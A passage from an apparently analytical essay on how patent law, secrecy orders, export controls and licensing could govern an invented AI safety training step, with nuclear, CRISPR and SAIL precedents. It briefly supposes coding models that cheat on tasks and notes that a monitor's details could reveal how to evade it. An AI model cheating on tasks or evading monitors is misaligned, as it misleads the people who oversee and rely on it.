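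In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court allowed an inventor to sue while an order was still in force. It said the trial could take place behind closed doors if that posed no serious risk to military secrets. But an inventor who has never been able to sell an invention will struggle to prove what it would have earned. A congressional committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

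Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a couple, applied in 2007 for a patent on a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the Air Force had the application kept secret. They sued in 2014 and settled the next year for $63,000.

The university group could easily do worse. In a compensation suit, the government may use any defence available under section 1498. Those defences probably include its free licence, which defeated the University of South Florida's claim over its mice. If so, the group could claim only for harm caused by the secrecy itself. If it had planned to license the step to everyone for free, it would have lost no royalties, even if the secrecy had greatly harmed the public.

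### Filing abroad

The Act also stops inventors from avoiding an order by applying in another country. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to file a patent application abroad, unless six months have passed since they filed in the US. A US application counts as a request for this licence. Inventors who want to file abroad before filing in the US must request one separately, and the USPTO expects about 6,900 of them a year to ask for fast handling.

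An inventor who fails to get the licence can lose the US patent, and one who deliberately goes without it faces the same criminal penalties as someone who breaks a secrecy order. The office can forgive a mistake if the application didn't reveal anything that would have been kept secret under the Act.

The Act's licence requirement applies to foreign patent applications, not to posting a paper online, where readers in any country can find it.

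### Orders in force

The Patent Office had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024, on September 30, 2024. The total rose to 6,543 in fiscal 2025, according to *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent lawyer. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page that now includes later figures, gives the same total and adds that the government issued 102 new orders that year and lifted 30, which accounts for the full increase of 72.

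| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Lifted | New, on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

Over the six years the government issued 776 orders and lifted 111. The yearly review seems to end very few of them.

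Most orders apply to work the government sponsored, often in military laboratories or at contractors. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) describes this as the government silencing itself. The Navy and the Air Force accounted for 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. None of the 356 was imposed on a private inventor, though such orders, which the office calls "John Doe" orders, averaged about 15 a year from 2020 to 2024.

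Few patent applications receive a secrecy order. Squires (2026) told Congress that the office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025. That is one new order for every 4,700 applications and one John Doe order for every 26,000. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) quotes Robert Stoll, a former commissioner, as saying that the work involves a few dozen of about 10,000 employees.

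No secrecy order on an AI method is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because an inventor under an order may not be free to mention it, and the statistics count orders by agency rather than by technology. The Federation of American Scientists noted in a report on the 2018 figures that nobody outside the government knows the full scope of invention secrecy, because the criteria are unpublished.

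Some safety techniques would be more likely than others to be put under secrecy orders. A method that stops a coding model from cheating has no obvious military use. But a test of whether a model can help someone design a nerve agent might have to include details of how to design one, and a monitor built for an intelligence agency's AI systems could reveal how to evade it.

### George Davida's cipher device

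The closest precedent for a secrecy order on the training step involves cryptography. With support from the National Science Foundation, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented a device for enciphering data. The university's patent foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. In April 1978, the Patent Office put the device under a secrecy order at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

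Davida and the university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly. The government lifted the order in June, about two months after imposing it, and the patent issued in 1980. Four private inventors in Seattle had also received an order that April, on a cheap voice scrambler, and the government did not lift it until October.

Nestor quotes the NSA's director as saying in 1979 that, if Davida had published in academic journals instead of seeking a patent, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". If he was right, the order did little for national security, because Davida could have published the same information without breaking the Act.

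Encryption, like a safety technique, protects the people who use it, so the public gains when more people have it. But an intelligence agency may want to deny that protection to other countries. An AI safety technique with a capability spillover creates a similar conflict. Davida's experience suggests that a university can win such a conflict quickly if it is willing to protest. However, this is one case, and it helped that the agency was trying to suppress academic work in a field where much was already public.

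### The free-speech objection

A secrecy order forbids speech in advance, which American lawyers call a prior restraint. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional unless the government can justify them. In 1971, for instance, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

Nestor argues that secrecy orders on private inventors should be harder to justify than the government's attempt to suppress the Pentagon Papers. The papers were government secrets that officials had already classified, whereas a private inventor's idea never belonged to the government and, before the order, is one of about half a million applications. Nestor accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order and that the Act as a whole may be constitutional, but she argues that some inventor could have a strong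 case against a particular order.

One reasonable reply is that the Pentagon Papers were mostly history, while a patent application contains instructions. The Supreme Court has suggested that the government may stop publication of some military facts, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Instructions for a working weapon seem closer to sailing dates than to history, but I doubt that instructions for making a language model cheat less are close to either.

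The government has mostly avoided this argument by saying that inventors lack standing, the right to bring the claim. When the Damnjanovics sought a ruling that their order violated the First Amendment, the Air Force answered that it had already lifted the order, so a ruling would change nothing. The court agreed and dismissed that part of the case.

An inventor who sues while the order is still in force has an ongoing injury but faces other obstacles. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence and sometimes ends the case, and an inventor who reveals too much while suing risks prosecution. Few people try. Nestor searched for suits that raised free speech under the Act's compensation rules and found two relevant ones, in one of which the inventor failed to identify a secrecy order.

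Nestor proposes letting inventors bring the claim after an order ends, much as the law sometimes pauses a filing deadline for people who couldn't sue in time. She also wants better ways for courts to review orders that are still secret. Either change would help a university group more than the current appeal to the Secretary of Commerce does.

### The effect on later inventions

Two studies have measured how secrecy orders affect innovation. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), by the economist Daniel Gross, examines the largest use of these orders, during the Second World War. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them together when the war ended. Because the orders fell much more heavily on some fields than others, Gross could compare how patenting changed in each.

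Companies moved their patenting away from fields with many orders, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after most of the orders had ended. Secrecy also held back sales of products based on the hidden inventions and slowed work that built on those inventions. But Gross found that the orders seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view.

Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues studied orders under the 1951 Act in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023). They matched patents that had been under a secrecy order with similar patents that had not, then counted the later patents that cited each one. They also compared the wording of later patents, because an inventor can build on an idea without citing it. The secret inventions had far fewer successors by both measures, and the researchers describe the missing work as a lost generation of inventions. The gap remained after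 the orders ended.

The online encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act* reports that a few months of secrecy can cut later citations by 15%, and that orders lasting up to five years cut them by 45% on average. These figures are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide.

A matched comparison can't rule out that the secret inventions might have had fewer civilian successors even if they had been public, because agencies choose inventions with military uses. This is less of a problem for Gross's study, because the wartime orders covered whole areas of electronics with large civilian markets. Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that secrecy does lasting harm.

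The size of that loss is harder to estimate in AI. Several laboratories often work on the same problem, so if an order hid one group's training step, another group might find something similar within months. Secrecy would then do little harm and bring little benefit. Hiding a technique that nobody else was close to finding would bring more benefit, but it would also do the most damage to later safety research.

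### Techniques that nobody files

A secrecy order can be issued only for an invention in a patent application, so the Act does not cover a technique that its inventor never tries to patent. Patent Office screeners never review a method that a company keeps as a trade secret or that a researcher publishes without applying for a patent.

Even an inventor who wants a patent can publish first and file within the one-year grace period. Nestor points out that this period has covered more kinds of disclosure abroad since 2013. If the university group used the whole year, developers everywhere would have read its paper before the Patent Office received the application, and a secrecy order would achieve almost nothing.

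Filing first doesn't guarantee secrecy either. The criminal penalty applies only to someone who knows about an order. If the group filed on Monday and posted its paper on Tuesday, before any order arrived, it would not have broken one. An order on one group's application also doesn't stop a laboratory in another country from finding and publishing the same step.

Nestor considers removing the grace period for inventions that end up under a secrecy order. She thinks this would be fair only if the government told inventors which technologies were at risk, since they could otherwise lose their patents for an innocent disclosure. She notes that Britain, which has its own power to keep patent applications secret, released its 2008 list of sensitive technologies with few deletions. Her proposal would make some inventors more careful, but it would have no effect on those who don't want a patent.

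More frequent orders could even widen the gap. If agencies started imposing them on AI methods, developers might file fewer applications in the affected fields, as companies did after the war. The government and everyone else would then see fewer new techniques.

### Classification

The government can keep some work secret by classifying it, even if no one has filed a patent application. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces by or for it. They must also expect that disclosure would damage national security, which is a stricter standard than the Invention Secrecy Act's "detrimental". A method developed under a defence contract can meet these conditions, but one that a company develops with its own money normally can't.

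University research falls in between, and federal policy favours keeping it open. The executive order bars agencies from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. Under a directive President Reagan issued in 1985, the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires secrecy, the agency should classify the project, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. An agency that gave the university an ordinary grant and later wanted to keep the training step secret would have a weak basis for classifying it.

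Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design can be secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen using public sources. In 1979 the government relied on this rule to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar information. Congress has not passed an equivalent rule for AI.

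### Export controls

Export controls can apply to privately funded work that nobody has patented. They restrict the transfer of listed technologies to other countries, and in many cases to foreign citizens inside the United States. A university laboratory with foreign students can therefore "export" a controlled method without sending anything abroad.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes the administration's wider approach as a de facto licensing system for AI models. The government had not published the framework behind it by October, so developers had no more warning of what it covered than inventors get from the Patent Office's classified list.

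That action took finished models out of use for 19 days. It shows that the government can act against an AI developer even when no one has filed a patent application, and much faster than it could complete a contested march-in. The action did not stop Anthropic from publishing a safety technique, so it is only an analogy for how the government might treat one.

Publication is the main limit on how the Commerce Department's export rules apply to a method. The rules generally don't cover information that is already public, or fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish. This exemption doesn't cover a company's unpublished training method, but it usually covers a university's planned paper. The university loses the exemption if it accepts a security restriction on publishing, for example by agreeing that the funding agency may veto its papers.

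Defense Department funding can come with tighter rules. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a regulation that treats public disclosure of certain unclassified technical data with military or space applications as equivalent to giving foreigners uncontrolled access. The regulation applies to grantees as well as employees and contractors. A group with a defence grant for a method of controlling autonomous weapons might need clearance before posting its results, even if it had never filed for a patent.

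An agency that may want to keep a safety technique secret therefore has to plan for this when it awards the money. It can classify the project or require approval before publication, but some universities refuse such terms, and many foreign researchers couldn't take part in classified work. If the grant contains neither condition, the group can normally put the training step online as soon as it works.

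## Patents held to restrict use: nuclear energy, gene editing and a proposal for AI

A patent owner can try to control a published invention by refusing licences, or by granting them only to people who accept limits on what they do with it. The American government tried to control nuclear energy this way during the Second World War, and a genetics institute now does something similar with gene editing. Several writers have proposed the same approach for AI.

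### Szilard's chain reaction

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Germany for London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits one atom and frees more neutrons to hit others. He applied for a British patent the following June, in an application the historian Alex Wellerstein describes on his blog, Restricted Data. The patent office accepted the application in March 1936 but did not publish it until September 1949, because Szilard had asked for secrecy under a 1907 law that let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown. A government department first had to agree to take the patent. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office turned it down in October 1935 and the Admiralty took it four months later.

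The same website calls Szilard the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb and says he wanted to prevent harmful use of the idea. Wellerstein doubts both claims. Nobody had discovered nuclear fission yet, and the patent describes no bomb. Szilard's worked example used carbon, beryllium and a double neutron that no one had observed, and he couldn't name an element that would keep the reaction going. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told the researcher Katja Grace that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans. Szilard hoped that British officials would read it and pay for experiments, but they didn't. He eventually lost faith in the idea and, as he recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, wrote to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent.

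The secrecy had few drawbacks, and it would have been a sensible precaution if the patent had contained a working design. But the secrecy applied only to Szilard's own document. After scientists announced the discovery of fission in early 1939, he asked other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. Those in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed. Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused, and published a measurement suggesting that uranium gave off enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Wellerstein thinks Szilard's campaign mattered more than the patent, even though it failed, because it got physicists used to reviewing papers for security before publication.

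### The Manhattan Project's patents

Joliot's group also applied for patents on a nuclear reactor, including two in the United States. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, became worried about the US applications. Granting them would make a description of a reactor public and give foreigners the rights to it, while contesting them would force the government to discuss atomic energy in public. The commissioner of patents suggested using a First World War law on secret applications, a forerunner of the Invention Secrecy Act, and Bush had both applications declared secret.

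The government then tried to own the whole field. Wellerstein reports in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that between 1942 and January 1947 the patent staff of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, recorded more than 5,600 inventions. They filed about 2,100 secret applications covering 493 classes of technology. Wellerstein estimates that the Patent Office has since granted at least 500 of the wartime applications. One of them, for a chemical process connected with enriching uranium, was filed in September 1945 and granted in July 2004.

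*The "patent control policy" of World War II and US 2,852,687* (IPBiz, 2009) quotes a 1942 letter in which Bush explained the plan to the British official Sir John Anderson. If each government held a large share of the patents in its own country, he wrote, nobody there could use atomic energy without a government licence. He added that other controls were possible, but it would be simpler not to need them. The plan was reasonable at the time, because no law yet regulated atomic energy and Congress could hardly debate one without revealing the project.

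Government ownership of the patents also kept anyone else from using them to influence policy. Szilard, who invented an early reactor with Enrico Fermi, tried to use his patent rights to gain a say in how the project was run. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, told him to sign the rights over or leave, and Szilard signed.

Bush had more trouble with the patents on plutonium. Glenn Seaborg's team at the University of California had done most of the basic work before any of them had a federal research contract, so the scientists, the university and Bush all wanted the rights. The dispute took a decade to settle, and the government paid each inventor $100,000. A modern agency could have a similar problem if the university group invented its training step and got it working before the grant began.

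The patents seem an odd way to control weapons because, as the law professor Picker (2014) points out, an enemy willing to attack the United States would not have respected its patents. Captain Robert Lavender, who ran the patent programme, gave a Senate committee a different reason for patenting the bomb itself. He expected outsiders to file applications as soon as the first one exploded, and he wanted the government to file first. Newman and Miller remark drily in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that anyone who built a private atomic bomb would infringe the public's property and could face a civil suit. Their point is fair, although Newman was hardly neutral, having been counsel to the Senate's atomic energy committee.

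Wellerstein concludes in *Patenting the bomb* (2008) that patents now seem "inadequate, if not unnecessary" for controlling nuclear weapons. They worked better as a defence, because they left scientists and contractors little power to obstruct the government. The French reactor patent applications failed in 1959. According to Restricted Data, an American court ruled that they didn't explain well enough how to build and use the invention.

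### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress replaced Bush's plan with direct regulation. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a company needed a licence from the new Atomic Energy Commission to make atomic devices, whatever patents it held. The Act also limited patents according to what the invention was for.

| Use of the invention | Effect of the 1946 Act on patents |
|---|---|
| Only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons | No new patents. Existing ones revoked, with compensation |
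| For those purposes and others, such as a vacuum pump | The owner keeps the patent but can't enforce it against those two uses |
| Nuclear research | The owner can't enforce the patent against researchers |
| Industry, such as a reactor for a ship | The Commission may let its licensees use the invention for a reasonable royalty |
| Medical treatment | Ordinary patent rights, though the Commission may take over the patent and pay for it |

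Newman and Miller think the law's handling of medical patents was a drafting mistake. It let the inventor of an atomic cancer treatment charge whatever patients would pay, while the owner of an industrial patent had to accept a reasonable fee.

The Act had fierce opponents. One former assistant commissioner of patents told a House committee that Congress had copied the patent section from the Soviet constitution. A better objection was that the Act weakened the financial incentive to invent, which the historian Turchetti illustrates with radioactive isotopes. Inventors who already held patents on producing them could now only claim compensation, and anyone with a new idea had less financial reason to pursue it. Congress rewrote the law in 1954. The current text, in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2181*, bans patents only on inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. Inventors in the wider field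 of atomic energy must still report their work to the government within 180 days, unless they apply for a patent in that time.

The research row is probably the most useful precedent for AI. Congress controlled the dangerous activity directly and kept patents from hindering research. A government that copied this approach would regulate dangerous AI systems and let any laboratory test or improve a safety technique without a patent licence.

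### What the Broad Institute forbids

CRISPR is a tool that lets biologists disable, replace or insert chosen pieces of DNA. The Broad Institute, an American research centre, owns important patents on it and has used its licences to forbid some applications. The table draws on *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) and the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*.

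| Licence | Field | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|
| Editas Medicine, 2014, exclusive | Preventing and treating human disease | Editing human embryos, eggs or sperm; editing animal cells to produce organs for human transplants |
| Monsanto, 2016, non-exclusive | Agriculture | Gene drives, sterile seeds, commercial tobacco research |
| Joint licences with the seed company Pioneer, non-exclusive | Agriculture | The same as Monsanto's |

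A gene drive makes an organism pass an altered gene to nearly all its offspring, so the gene can spread through a wild population. Gene drives might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but they might also damage an ecosystem. Sterile seeds would force farmers to buy new seed every year. Rozen, the Broad's chief business officer, sets out the terms in more detail in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*. They include sensible exceptions, such as allowing a company to work with naturally sterile plants or to use tobacco plants to manufacture other products.

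The restriction binds a licensee because the licence is the company's only permission to use the invention. If Monsanto used CRISPR to make a gene drive, it would be acting without permission, and the Broad could sue it for patent infringement as well as breach of contract. A licence can also set penalties in advance. The Broad gives academic and nonprofit researchers the tools for free, so its commercial licences don't cover most of the scientists who might experiment with a gene drive.

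Guerrini and colleagues make a good case for such terms. A patent owner can act alone, while a law or an international standard needs many people to agree. The owner often invented the technology and may see the dangers first. The ban also ends with the patent, and by then legislators have had years to decide what they want.

There is little evidence that anyone enforces these restrictions. Guerrini and colleagues say courts can enforce them, but cite no case in which a patent owner has asked a court to do so, and there seems to be no public record of a lawsuit over the Broad's restrictions. Licensees may be obeying, but they may also have given up very little by doing so. No company had sold sterile seeds, and in 2000 a United Nations body had recommended a moratorium on developing them, so Monsanto gave up something it was unlikely to do anyway. Its example is therefore little evidence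 of whether a company would obey a restriction that cost it a significant amount of money.

A licence also has no effect on people who don't need it. Chinese researchers had already used CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. The University of California was challenging the Broad's patents, so a company might have ended up needing permission from a different owner with different ethical standards. Restrictions also lower the price of a licence, which gives the owner a reason to leave them out.

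Guerrini and colleagues report that the MIT scientist Kevin Esvelt meant to enforce patents on gene drives against academics who used the technology without disclosing their research plans and the safety issues involved. Researchers who disclosed both could continue to build gene drives.

### Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement

In *Science* in 2023, Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed a similar bargain for AI, in which developers get access to useful work in return for behaving well. They called it "Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement", and Schmit and Wagner explain it in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*. A copyleft licence requires anyone who builds on a work to pass on the same terms.

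The people who create a model or a set of training data would own the rights and release their work for free. In return, the licence might require users to assess and disclose the risks of their products, label AI-generated video and report any bias they discover. Each owner would give a central body the power to enforce the licence. Schmit and Wagner call this body a "troll for good", after patent trolls, which are companies that buy up patents to sue people. The body could fine offenders, recall dangerous models and encourage whistleblowers. Schmit and Wagner leave open who would run it, where it would sit and what exactly would count as ethical.

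If the university group released its code and its examples of cheating on these terms, a company that used them to train a coding assistant would have to disclose the assistant's risks, and so would a startup that later adapted the assistant. If the startup hid a serious failure, the central body would deal with it. This is an advantage because a university licensing office that already loses money is unlikely to sue a software company over its risk disclosures. The scheme could also grow, since each developer that joined would add to the shared work that outsiders couldn't use.

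The law may not support the licence, however. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright mostly doesn't cover a model's weights (its trained parameters) or its outputs, so there may be no copyright to license. They found that AI companies had suspended some users' accounts for breaking their terms, but that none had sought damages or an injunction to enforce them. They also worry that private restrictions discourage honest research and limit competition, and would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to ban.

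*The case for contextual copyleft* (2026) proposes a licence whose obligations would pass from training data to any model trained on it. This might help with code or essays, but it would do less for the group's examples of cheating, because a company could argue that they were only facts.

A patent on the training step would solve part of the problem, if courts upheld it, because it would bind even companies that had never agreed to any terms. But the patent would only let the central body sue those companies, and it would need the government's help to fine them.

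### A viral licence for safety

The proposal resembles an idea from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Vendrov and Kozak's *A Viral License for AI Safety* proposes a licence modelled on the GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft software licence. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must release the whole program on the same terms. Their licence would pass on safety duties instead. AI researchers build on each other's code and models, so a few widely used releases could spread the duties widely.

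They suggest several possible clauses:

- *Audit.* The developer accepts some form of outside check on its safety.
- *Review before release.* An outside safety researcher examines a model before the public gets it, or the developer gives a week's warning.
- *Best practices.* The developer follows a fixed list of precautions, such as attacking its own model to find weaknesses.
- *Windfall.* A company that becomes extremely successful gives some of its earnings away.
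- *Join the winner.* If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence, its rivals stop competing with it and help. The clause comes from OpenAI's charter.

The licence might also require everyone to follow its latest version, because many of the necessary safety measures don't exist yet. A committee could decide who had broken the terms, with the courts as a last resort. Vendrov and Kozak note that courts in several countries have forced large companies to comply with the GPL.

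A commenter replied that large companies have instead learned from those cases to avoid GPL code altogether and write their own version. Another pointed out that the GPL threatens a company's profits, whereas a safety licence would let it keep them all and require only some precautions. That seems right for the less demanding clauses. It is less convincing for a clause that lets outsiders rewrite the company's duties every year, and a promise among rivals to stop competing might well break antitrust law. A third commenter doubted that anyone could turn broad principles into terms clear enough for a company's lawyer to tell whether it was complying.

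Patents would make this licence harder to avoid. A company can get around a copyright by writing its own program, but it would still infringe a patent on the method the program uses. The GPL's main duties also begin only when someone distributes the code, and an AI developer that trains a model in private and sells access over the internet may never do that. A patent licence could impose its duties as soon as training begins.

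### Patenting a technology to delay it

Another forum post, *Patent Trolling to Save the World*, proposes using patents to block technologies that are too dangerous. An activist would invent a profitable but harmful technique, patent it, and sue anyone who used it. The author, who admits to knowing next to nothing about patent law, gives the example of Flash Attention, which speeds up a central calculation in language models. If an activist had patented it and refused to license it, language models would have been slower and less profitable, and fewer people might have worked on dangerous capabilities.

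The plan has some appeal. It needs a patent owner and a court, but no new legislation. A US patent could cause delays well beyond the United States if the leading developers work there. A nonprofit wouldn't have to invent everything itself, because it could also buy suitable patents from inventors who shared its worries.

The author recognised several problems, including the difficulty of detecting infringement inside a secretive company and the fact that a patent applies only in the country that granted it. Patents also expire after 20 years, so an activist who is further ahead than that would publish the dangerous idea and lose the right to block it before anyone else would have thought of it. This is probably a minor worry in AI, because few training methods stay important for that long.

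Disclosure is a much bigger problem. A commenter pointed out that a patent explains the technique to everyone, including people who will ignore the patent. The threat of lawsuits could also lead AI companies to build up their own patents to bargain with, which would mean publishing methods they currently keep secret. The author conceded that this changed their mind about using the strategy to reduce extinction risk from AI.

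The proposal also faces a legal problem that the post does not discuss. In eBay v. MercExchange (2006), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner who proves infringement is not automatically entitled to an injunction. The judge must consider, among other things, whether money would be adequate compensation and whether an injunction would harm the public. An activist who sells no product would have trouble showing that money wasn't enough. A large AI developer might then pay a royalty and continue its work without delay.

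Another commenter suggested patenting many ideas without doing the research, since the US patent office doesn't require a working version. That would avoid advancing the technology, but an application that only named a promising idea for training AI would probably fail for lack of detail, as the French reactor applications did.

### Restriction and leverage in the invented example

The forum author wanted to hold back a harmful technique, but the university group's training step is mostly beneficial, so refusing to license it would also do harm. Suppose ten developers each train a model that cheats on 20% of its tasks, and the step would cut this to 10%. The university refuses to license anyone. Six developers comply, and the other four use the step abroad or without getting caught. The average cheating rate is then 16%, compared with 10% if all ten had used the step. The four that used it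 also have cheaper training and better products than the six that complied.

The saving lets each developer do only about 11% more training, which seems a small danger compared with a model that cheats twice as often. Refusing a licence could make sense if cheaper training were dangerous enough, but refusing everyone would give the funding agency a good reason to use its march-in rights.

The university might instead copy the Broad and forbid a particular use, such as training AI for autonomous weapons. The Broad's ban on gene drives makes sense because gene editing makes them practical to build. But a weapons developer could respond to the university's ban by training its model without the university's step, which would make the weapon more likely to cheat on its task. A ban can prevent a use only if the technique is hard to do without, and this will seldom be true of a safety technique.

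Attaching conditions to access looks more promising. The university could offer the step for free to any developer that lets outsiders test its models and publishes the results. A developer that spends $100 million on training would save $10 million by using the step, so it would have good reason to accept if the tests cost $2 million. If the university also demanded a delay that cost $30 million, the developer would probably refuse, unless it valued the reduction in cheating at another $22 million or more. It might also find a way around the patent, or use the step without permission and hope that nobody noticed.

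The university's bargaining power therefore comes from what the step is worth to the developer, and much of that value is capability spillover. The cost saving is the most worrying thing about the step, but it also gives companies a reason to accept conditions. If the step made models more honest but training more expensive, few developers would accept conditions to use it, and the university would do better to give it away.

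Conditions do some harm to safety even when most developers accept them, because those who refuse go without the step. If two of the ten refused, average cheating would be 12% instead of 10%, and the outside tests would have to do enough good to make up for the difference. This is a reason to keep the terms modest. Developers might readily agree to report serious cases of cheating, for instance, but few would let the university decide when they can release a model.

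The licence could give the university a right to inspect training records, which would make it easier to check on companies that had signed it, but not on those that hadn't. The conditions would also last only as long as developers wanted to use the licensed step. Once a better method came along, a company could switch to it and stop the outside tests. A government that wanted the tests to continue would have to require them by law.

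## Patents shared on condition: the Shared AI License Foundation and OpenAI's pledge

A patent owner can also ask a developer to let others use the developer's own patents, which may be less of a burden than outside tests. Several AI companies made an agreement like this in April 2026, when they launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). OpenAI did not join, but it had already promised to use its patents only defensively. Neither arrangement is mainly about safety, but a government could copy the terms of either for a technique it has funded.

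### The Shared AI License Foundation

The Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, announced its launch on April 8. Its founders, who sit on its board, are Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Genentech, a biotechnology company owned by Roche. It also named the software companies Block and Figma as members and eBay and TD Bank as board observers.

Each member of the Shared AI License Foundation lets the others use its patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) describes the licence as worldwide, royalty-free and non-exclusive. Members can't transfer or sublicense it. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies.

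The licence also covers software that supports foundation models, including software for training them. It excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces and versions of a model built for a particular field, according to *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026).

SAIL's announcement mentions more than 33,000 patent families that its members have filed or bought since 2019. (A family is the set of patents on one invention in different countries.) The members share far fewer. Scherer cites LexisNexis data suggesting that the licence would cover about 41% of Anthropic's patents, but only 4.3% of IBM's, 3% of Microsoft's and 1.7% of Meta's. IBM and Microsoft would still supply about 92% of the shared patents, and Anthropic 0.3%. Anthropic therefore gets permission to use far more patents than it contributes, but it gives up control over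 a larger share of its own patents than the other three companies do.

OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI were outside SAIL at launch. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Scherer that several leading companies want to keep their tools proprietary because they are doing well. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation thought membership could "snowball", since each new member makes joining more useful for the next. That doesn't seem to have happened yet. *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026) reported that SAIL was still looking for members in late May, and none of those four companies appears to have joined since.

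### Does the licence cover safety techniques?

Section 6.5 of SAIL's membership agreement defines the technologies that members share. The public summaries of the licence don't mention safety techniques, so the table below is based on the summaries' general terms. The exact wording of section 6.5 could change some of the answers.

| Safety technique | Does the SAIL licence cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
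| The invented training step | Probably | Members share patents on software for training foundation models |
| A monitor that checks a chatbot's answers for cheating | Unclear | It could be supporting software or part of a user application |
| A method of making a medical chatbot refuse dangerous requests | Probably not | The licence excludes versions of a model built for one field |
| A chip that shuts a model down if it leaves its data centre | No | The licence excludes hardware |

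If the training step is covered, members can use it for any purpose the licence allows, including cheaper training. SAIL's stated aim is faster AI development, so it has no reason to limit capability spillover. CMS also notes that companies must handle copyright and other rights separately, so a member that wanted the university group's code or data would have to ask for them.

### OpenAI's pledge

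OpenAI's pledge was public by October 2024 and is only one sentence long. In OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), the company promises to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not do any of the following:

- threaten or assert a claim against OpenAI
- start a proceeding against it
- help someone else do either of these
- "engage in activities that harm us or our users"

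In some ways the pledge is more generous than SAIL's licence. It covers all of OpenAI's patents, including any on safety techniques, and nobody has to join, pay or offer patents in return.

The conditions are broad, however. The first two aren't limited to patent disputes, so a newspaper that sued OpenAI over copyright could lose the pledge's protection. Law360's *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'* points out that OpenAI seems to have kept the option of bringing "defensive" patent suits against anyone who acts against it first.

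The last condition covers harm to OpenAI or its users and doesn't require a legal claim. Few people would mind if OpenAI sued a company that cheated ChatGPT's users out of their savings, but a rival that wins OpenAI's customers also harms OpenAI in the ordinary sense. A safety researcher who publishes a way to make a model ignore its rules might harm users for a few weeks, even if the publication leads to a fix. OpenAI does not define harm, say who decides whether it has occurred, or offer any time to remedy it.

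Model copying could plausibly lead to a dispute. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information about competitors that extract results from their models in breach of the terms of service. The report doesn't mention patents, but OpenAI would presumably regard such copying as harmful, in which case the pledge would leave it free to sue.

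Free-software licences have mostly moved in the opposite direction. According to a message in *For Approval*, a mailing-list discussion of a proposed licence called OpenMDW, the IBM Public License had a penalty that could apply even to patent claims unrelated to the licensed software. Facebook's unpopular patent term was similar. Later licences tended to limit the penalty to people who claim that the licensed work itself infringes their patents. Some licences also allow time to correct a mistake. A copyleft licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, gives users 30 days to comply after they are notified that they have broken its notice rules.

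It is also uncertain how far the pledge binds OpenAI. A SAIL member has a contract, but a company relying on the pledge would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had made a clear promise and that relying on it was reasonable. The vagueness of the last condition would make both harder to show. The pledge also includes nothing about what happens if OpenAI sells a patent.

### The Open Invention Network

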